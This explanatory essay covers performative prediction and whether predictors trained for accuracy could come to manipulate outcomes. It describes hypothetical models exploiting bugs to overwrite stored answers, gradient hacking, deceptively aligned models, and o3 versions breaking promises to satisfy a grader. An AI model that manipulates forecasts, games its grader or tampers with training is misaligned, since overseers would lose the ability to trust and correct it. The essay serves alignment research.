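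Suppose a person goes running on half of all mornings. Each percentage point the forecast moves away from 50% shifts the person's actual chance of running by 1.5 points in the same direction, within limits of 5% and 95%. A forecast of 50% is correct, but random outcomes soon move the learner away from it. At a forecast of 52%, the actual chance is 53%, so the forecast tends to keep rising. It ends near 95% or 5%, where the expected squared error is 0.0475, compared with 0.25 at 50%.

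Demski described the machine and the person as carrying out an optimization together, although neither set out to make the person predictable and the learning algorithm does not explicitly search for a fixed point. If the predictor learns to anticipate the drift, it will predict the endpoint directly, and some of the search will then happen inside the predictor. This process gives much weaker guarantees than logical induction does.

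### Stable predictors, optimal predictors and scoring rules

The formal study of such effects is called "performative prediction", after the 2020 paper *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues. Let R(a, b) be the expected loss of predictor b on the data that arise when predictor a is in use. A predictor a is performatively stable if no b makes R(a, b) lower than R(a, a), with a held fixed. It is performatively optimal if it minimizes R(a, a), where both slots change together. Demski's equation for the Nash equilibrium has the same two slots. In the festival example, 0.6 is stable and 1 is optimal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains stability as meaning that the data a stable predictor produces cannot refute its optimality.

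Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a coin whose bias shifts with the forecast. For one choice of numbers in their formula, the stable forecast is 63% heads, which is correct. The optimal forecast is 70%, but the coin then lands heads 65% of the time. They proved that retraining converges to a stable predictor if the loss is smooth and curved enough and the data respond weakly enough to the predictor. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal predictors are close together.

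They can be far apart when predictions strongly influence outcomes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) therefore develops algorithms that minimize R(a, a) directly. That may suit a bank that bears the cost of its own errors, but for the festival the same objective would lead to a forecast of 1.

Other scoring rules can have the same problem as squared error. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its true beliefs, provided the forecast cannot affect the event. Squared error and log loss are both strictly proper. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation when forecasts affect a yes-or-no event, and constructs a class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

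Oesterheld and colleagues proved more generally that for every strictly proper scoring rule, some reactions have a single fixed point that does not get the best score, even among reactions that dampen every change in the forecast. They also showed that if the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. The festival example shows why. At a fixed point the direct slope is zero, so the forecast can be optimal only if the indirect slope, 0.5(1 − 2p), is also zero, which happens only at p = 0.5.

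The size of the distortion depends on how strongly the forecast influences the event. For squared error on a yes-or-no event, a bound from Oesterheld and colleagues implies that the best-scoring forecast differs from the true chance by at most half the slope of the reaction. In the festival example, the slope is 0.5, so the gap can be at most 0.25, and it is actually 0.2. If the chance were 0.54 + 0.1p, where p is the forecast, the fixed point would still be 0.6, but the best-scoring forecast would be 0.6125, only about one percentage point above the true chance.

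For yes-or-no events, designers can shrink the gap further with special scoring rules, some of which bring the best forecast as close to the truth as desired. But the penalty for the same mistake then varies enormously with the probability. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake near 2/3 and only a few cents near 1/2, and a trained model might learn to be accurate only where the stakes are high. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength.

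### Two remedies and their limits

One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each way people might respond. In the Covid-19 example, the forecast would put the probability of many cases at 0 if people distance and 1 if they don't, and both numbers would stay correct after publication. Boeken and colleagues show that this makes a correct forecast possible again whenever the forecast affects the outcome only through the listed responses. They concede that this assumption may be hard to justify in practice.

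Conditional forecasts also give a forecaster a new way to mislead. Suppose a clinic chooses between treatment A, which cures 50% of patients, and treatment B, which cures 25%. It picks the treatment with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster leads the clinic to A and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster that gives A a 20% chance and B its true 25% leads the clinic to B and has a lower expected error, about 0.19. The clinic never uses A, so it never discovers that the forecast for A was false. Boeken and colleagues proved that, without restrictions on how forecasts affect decisions, the usual proper scoring rules cannot guarantee correct conditional forecasts.

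They offer two ways around this. The clinic could score the forecaster mainly on how well patients do and add a small reward for accuracy. This requires the clinic to put a value on each result and to know that the best treatment beats the others by some minimum margin. Alternatively, the scorer could estimate how unpredictable the event was and subtract that from the error. In the festival example this leaves (0.5p − 0.3)², which is zero at p = 0.6 and 0.04 at p = 1. The estimate needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast and response, so a single festival would not be enough.

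Hudson instead makes predictors compete on their conditional forecasts. Each predictor's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores sum to zero. Steering the clinic toward an easier question gives no predictor an advantage, because the question becomes easier for all of them. Suppose the clinic believes the more favourable of two forecasts for each treatment, and A's true chance is 50%. If one predictor gives A 20% and the other gives it 50%, the clinic uses A. The first predictor has an expected error of 0.34 and the second 0.25, so the first loses by 0.09. If both give 20%, either can gain 0.09 by switching to 50%.

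Competition also fixes the festival example. Suppose two forecasters announce p and r, and readers react to the average. The first forecaster's expected advantage, its rival's error minus its own, is

½[(r − 0.6)² − (p − 0.6)²]

so its best forecast is 0.6 whatever the rival does. The bus line shows why this shortcut isn't safe in general. If both forecasters announce 0.7, one can switch to 0.05 and pull the average down to 0.375. The town then gives up on the line, and the forecaster that caused the surprise wins by 0.42.

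Hudson's proof covers conditional forecasts and assumes that all the predictors have the same information. Hudson also shows that, among rules that treat all outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this kind of honesty, so the incentive is unlikely to arise by accident. Hudson tested the method without real-world data, in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training updates deliberately included the effect of forecasts on decisions. Without competition, models became more accurate about the actions taken but less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Competitive training avoided these problems and reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it.

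### People adjusting to a fixed prediction

In the festival example, the forecaster learns while the public's reaction stays the same. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested the reverse, with predictions that never changed and people who could adapt. In each of five rounds, 201 participants chose between taking only Box B and taking both boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if a supposed AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted both. Participants saw the prediction only after choosing. The program always predicted "only Box B" for 100 people and "both" for the other 101, regardless of their choices.

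The share of correct predictions nevertheless rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The increase came from the group that the program always predicted would take both boxes. By the last round, only 30.6% of them were still taking Box B alone. The other group showed no clear change. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58% on average, so growing trust does not explain the result.

Naito and Shirado interpret the rise as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the payments could explain it more simply. When the program always predicted both boxes, Box B was always empty. People who took only that box earned nothing, so they could have learned to take the dollar in Box A without believing in the AI. The experiment had no comparison group that received the same payments without a supposed AI, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, the prediction changed people's rewards as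 well as their expectations, so it worked more like the bank's interest rate than the festival forecast.

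## Could a predictor come to pursue accuracy as a goal?

The festival forecaster that settles at 0.6 has no goal. Its training adjusts a number until the adjustments cancel out. A more capable model might contain a search process that aims for low loss. The model could then change the world to lower its loss, even if training had never rewarded doing so.

### Aiming at the stored number

In a comment on *Partial Agency*, Dai described an inner optimizer whose goal concerns the physical memory that holds the loss or the correct answer. As long as the model cannot reach that memory, it can lower the loss only by answering well, so it looks like an honest predictor. Once it understands the computer well enough, it could output a string that exploits a bug in the code that handles its answers, take over the machine, and overwrite the stored answer.

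Hubinger said he would be very surprised to see a model pursue a goal about a memory location. He expected training to produce goals that are simple, quick to compute and easy to define in terms of the model's inputs. Evolution, for example, gave animals an aversion to pain, which they can feel, rather than a desire to spread their DNA, which they would first have had to understand. Similarly, a model would need a detailed picture of its own computer before it could represent a goal about a memory location. Hubinger made an exception for deceptively aligned models, which behave well in training to serve some other goal later.

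Dai answered that simpler goals would also score worse. If the questions are varied enough, a model pursuing any simpler goal will sometimes give answers that don't minimize the loss, and training will penalize it each time. With enough training and computing power, this should eventually produce a model whose goal is to minimize the loss itself, although Dai allowed that a deceptively aligned model might appear first.

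Another commenter pointed out that errors in the stored answers add to this pressure. Suppose a clerk records every drizzly day as dry. On those days, a model that aims to predict the clerk's record will score better than one that aims to predict the true weather. This favours predicting the record, but it favours altering the record only if the model gets chances to do so during training.

Even then, gradient descent would not strengthen the tampering in the usual way. In the rain example, each training step is η(y − p). If the model replaced the stored answer y with its own forecast p, the step would be zero and training would not change the model. Tampering would therefore protect a goal the model already had, but not create one. Researchers use the term "gradient hacking" for any way a model might deliberately influence how gradient descent changes it.

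Demski did not think that partial agency ruled out inner optimizers. Besides noting that they lack rivals, he pointed out that a model's behaviour in training need not reveal its values. A model could give myopic answers throughout training and still have longer-term values. It could also have a goal that concerns only the current question but is very different from accuracy. Neither kind needs an opportunity to manipulate its training data.

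Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, described how a Bayesian learner might go wrong if one of its hypotheses is an agent. The agent could forecast correctly until it had gained enough weight, then give one forecast chosen for its irreversible effect on the world. If that forecast proved wrong, the learner would reduce the agent's weight, but possibly too late.

### Does a predictor recognize itself?

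A predictor can try to reduce its own loss only if it can identify itself in its model of the world. John_Maxwell argued that ordinary training gives it no reason to do so. He called machine learning systems "dualists" about themselves, because they treat data about themselves like any other data. Such a system might model the Predict-O-Matic as a machine that makes accurate forecasts without identifying that machine as itself.

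Maxwell also asked what would happen if a question depended on the machine's next answer. A full simulation of the machine would have to contain another simulation, and so on, so the system would probably use a rough description of itself instead. It could not use its actual answer, because it would not have one yet. He compared this with a stock analyst who decides not to publish a column after realizing it would move the price. Checking whether an answer would affect the outcome is an extra step, and Maxwell expected that someone would have to build it in.

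Hubinger replied that training that favours simple models should discourage dualism. If the data reveal enough about the predictor, the model has to represent how the predictor makes forecasts, but it already contains the machinery that makes them. A simpler model would use the same machinery for both. Maxwell objected that the machinery is not part of the data, and that a compression program is not especially good at compressing its own source code. Hubinger answered that in a network such as GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, training determines almost everything about how the model predicts, so a second copy of the machinery would be part of what training simplifies.

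Hubinger's description fits modern networks better, but sharing machinery doesn't imply that a network recognizes itself. People, for example, use their own reactions to guess how others will react without mistaking the others for themselves.

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought he and Maxwell disagreed because they had different kinds of training in mind. He agreed that a predictor trained on a fixed dataset would probably remain a dualist, because its answers could not affect the outcomes used to score it. But in online learning, he argued, a model that understood its own influence would forecast better, so training should select for such a model.

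A variant of the festival example supports Finnveden on this. Let the chance of a sell-out be 0.3 + sp, where s measures how strongly the public follows the forecast p. The correct forecast is 0.3/(1 − s), which is 0.4 when s is 0.25 and 0.6 when s is 0.5. Gradient descent over many festivals would favour a model that had learned this formula, because it would also be right about festivals with new values of s. The model would learn how forecasts affect events without acquiring any preference about which events happen.

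Finnveden also expected a learner that "just tries things until something works" to end up looking for fixed points. But in the original festival example, such a learner would go past the fixed point, because doing so lowers its average error.

A predictor's rough description of itself can also become true because the predictor uses it. A commenter called Bunthut imagined a predictor whose world model contains the rule that it always gives the self-fulfilling forecast that leads to the most paperclips. In the example, someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for 100 years. A low forecast would make the person neglect the records and rely on paper, which needs paperclips. The predictor therefore concludes that it will give the lowest self-fulfilling forecast, and gives it. The forecast is correct, so the outcome provides no evidence against the rule. Bunthut suggested asking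 only what would happen if the person acted immediately, before learning anything else, but doubted that this would help when many people act on forecasts from their own predictors.

### Easier things to predict

A predictor could model itself in detail and still not care about being right. In a 2023 podcast interview, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, speculated about how it might come to care. He suggested that a system trained very hard to predict humans might come to like things that fit its definition of a human but are much easier to predict. A powerful system with that preference might replace people with them.

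Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, replied that training on an objective almost never produces a desire to maximize that objective. In his view, language models predict text without wanting to predict it. Water flows to where its gravitational energy is lowest, but it does not dig out lake beds to get lower still. Human brains constantly predict what the eyes will see, yet people do not sit in dark rooms to make those predictions easier. Pope later conceded that he had overstated his point about humans, because people might come to dislike unpredictable surroundings if bad experiences often followed.

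He also observed that when a prompt tells language models they can influence their future training data, they choose what the character described in the prompt would choose, not simply the most predictable text. This bears on Yudkowsky's worry more directly than the analogies do, but the observation was informal, and the answers may reflect the character more than the model. A stronger test would let a model's ordinary outputs affect which text it had to predict later, without telling the model, and measure whether the outputs drifted toward text that was easier to predict.

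Pope seems right that a network's low loss is not evidence that it wants low loss. But the comparison with water cannot show what a network with a search process would search for, because water has no such process.

### Text that stays fixed and text that comes back

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token of existing text. At each position, the training process supplies the words the author wrote, whatever the model predicted. If the text begins "the ship sank in the" and the model predicts "harbour", training still continues from the author's next word, so the model's prediction cannot make the rest of the text easier to predict.

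Later words do affect how the model learns to process earlier ones. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the computation at each position can use intermediate results from earlier positions. Gradient descent therefore adjusts the computation at "ship" partly based on how well it helps predict later words. The model might give up a little accuracy on the next word to prepare for later ones.

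Wu, Morris and Levine tested this in 2024 by blocking the training adjustments that come from later words, in effect placing a stop-gradient between positions. On an artificial task, they found clear evidence that normal training makes models prepare for later words. In ordinary language modelling, the results mostly suggested that what helped predict the next word also happened to help with later ones, although larger models prepared more. In both cases, the model is preparing for text it cannot change.

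This is no longer true when a model's outputs become training data, for example when people publish text a model wrote and developers train later models on it. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that this creates a feedback loop. He drew on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which brains reduce prediction error both by revising their beliefs and by acting to make the world fit them. A language model trained on fixed text does only the first. Kulveit expected models to tend more toward the second as more of their effects on the world fed back into their training.

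In comments on John_Maxwell's post, Kosoy gave a simple model of such a loop. A predictor cannot list the probability of every possible speech, so Kosoy assumed that it would output one sample from its distribution, as language models do. The model has two possible outcomes, A and B. When the predictor outputs B, B always happens, and when it outputs A, A happens 99% of the time.

If the predictor outputs B with frequency f, B happens with frequency f + 0.01(1 − f). If developers repeatedly retrain it to match that new frequency, the share of A falls by 1% each round. Starting from one half, the share is about 18% after 100 rounds, and it approaches zero. The predictor converges on B, the answer that always makes itself true, although it has no preference for B.

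The loop can therefore make the world more predictable even if no model has that goal and gradient descent never rewards an output for making later text easier to predict.

### When a grader scores the output

After pretraining, developers usually train language models further with reinforcement learning. The model writes a response, a grader (often a program) scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model now learns to act, so training reinforces outputs that raise the score, however they raise it.

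This reverses the festival result for a forecaster. Suppose developers publish forecasts sampled from the model, wait to see whether each festival sells out, and reward a low squared error. A policy-gradient update compares forecasts by the results that followed them, so on average it uses the full slope of −0.1 and pushes the forecast past 0.6 toward 1, even if the model has no inner goal.

Reinforcement learning may also produce such a goal. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the resulting behaviour causes the pattern to be selected. A reward-seeking pattern leads a model to take whichever actions it predicts will earn a high reward, so the pattern can succeed on many different tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a simple goal, whereas Hubinger thought a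 goal about the stored loss would be complicated. These views may differ partly because today's models are trained on a lot of text about graders and training, so they already have the concepts that reward-seeking requires.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow their grader when it disagrees with their developers. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

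Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. In a late version of o3, the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. In an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers ran similar tests with harmless coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly chose what the grader rewarded as training went on, while their choices between other authorities changed little.

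These results show that the models' behaviour came to depend more on what they had learned about the grader. They do not show whether the models valued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the researchers' definition of reward-seeking covers both. The tasks also required the models to satisfy a grader, not to change events to fit a forecast. But Højmark and colleagues make an argument that strengthens Dai's answer to Hubinger. Developers normally try to remove a wrong goal by adding training tasks on which pursuing it leads to a low score, but a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward will score well on those tasks too.

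In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show which part of o3's training caused the effect.

Researchers have begun to describe mathematically why such traits spread. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

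Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z records whether a response has the trait, w is how strongly training favours the response, and a bar marks an average. Suppose that half of a model's responses mention the grader, and that these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. If training weights responses by their success, the covariance is 0.05 and the average success is 0.5, so the share that mention the grader rises by 0.1, to 60%.

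Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't cause the success being rewarded. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, reward depended only on the quality of an action, yet a trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor actions became rarer. A trait that never appeared in any response could not spread.

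*Physics of RL* uses another toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. For illustration, suppose each training step multiplies the strength of every pattern that succeeds by 1.01, and a habit that works on only one kind of task starts out 1,000 times stronger than reward-seeking, which works on every kind. After 1,000 steps on that kind of task, both have grown equally, so the habit is still 1,000 times stronger. If the steps are instead spread evenly over ten kinds of task, only 100 of them strengthen the habit, which grows 2.7-fold. All 1,000 strengthen reward-seeking, which grows about 21,000-fold and overtakes the habit.

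### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design meant to prevent such goals from forming. The predictor, part of a planned system called Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed dataset. The dataset would record most text as something that somebody said. The predictor would then treat a sentence expressing a wish to avoid shutdown as evidence about its writer, not as an example to imitate.

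Training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that the effects of deploying a prediction never influence which predictor is selected. This applies to the training objective, each update and the choice between checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training). The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers.

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a capable system trained to minimize prediction error would learn to influence the world. They reply that training would not reward such influence, because each run uses only data that already exist. Developers may later add observations of a forecast's effects to the dataset for a new run, which brings back a slow version of Kulveit's loop. But the design treats publishing a forecast as an action with effects, so the predictor can learn what would follow from publishing a forecast of 0.6 or 1.

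They also warn developers not to choose checkpoints by their errors after deployment. Choosing them this way would be an easy mistake, and it could reward manipulation for the same reason that population-based training does when each learner has its own audience.

A separate program, called the scaffold, decides what to publish. It searches for fixed points. If there are several, as with the bus line, it chooses between them by an explicit rule, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. People can audit this rule, whereas a choice made inside a network could go unnoticed. If there is no fixed point, the scaffold can publish the forecast that comes closest to being one.

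Consequence-invariance formally means that training would work the same way if one swapped future outcomes that were equally likely beforehand. In the paper's example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and if the predictor forecasts a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that it will move right, that becomes the true probability. Left and right are mirror images, so an invariant predictor cannot steer the marker toward +5 from every position, because any pull toward +5 on one side of zero comes with an equal pull toward −5 on the other. But it could steer the marker toward zero from both sides, since that pattern is its own mirror image.

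Training could still produce a harmful predictor by accident, but Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set threshold, even behind a guardrail that withholds answers it predicts to be risky. They group predictors into bands with similar loss. If R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band, then the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million.

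The proof's conclusion depends on R and C both being small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and very few patterns of error are coordinated like that. The argument for a small C is that the training signal does not favour those patterns. The wider safety case also assumes that the dataset and the starting assumptions do not favour harm, and that even an ideal predictor would be safe enough behind the guardrail. The result does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or interactions between several predictors.

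Hubinger's point about simplicity is a reason to doubt that R is small. If an inner optimizer is a compact way to reach a low loss, one mechanism could coordinate all the necessary errors, and dangerous predictors might be common among those with low loss. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an optimizer would either show up in the explanations the system generates or have to sustain a pattern of errors that they expect to be rare. They cannot calculate R or C directly, so they suggest training many networks and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. This search would refute the claim that R is small if it found many dangerous networks, but it could not prove the claim by finding none.
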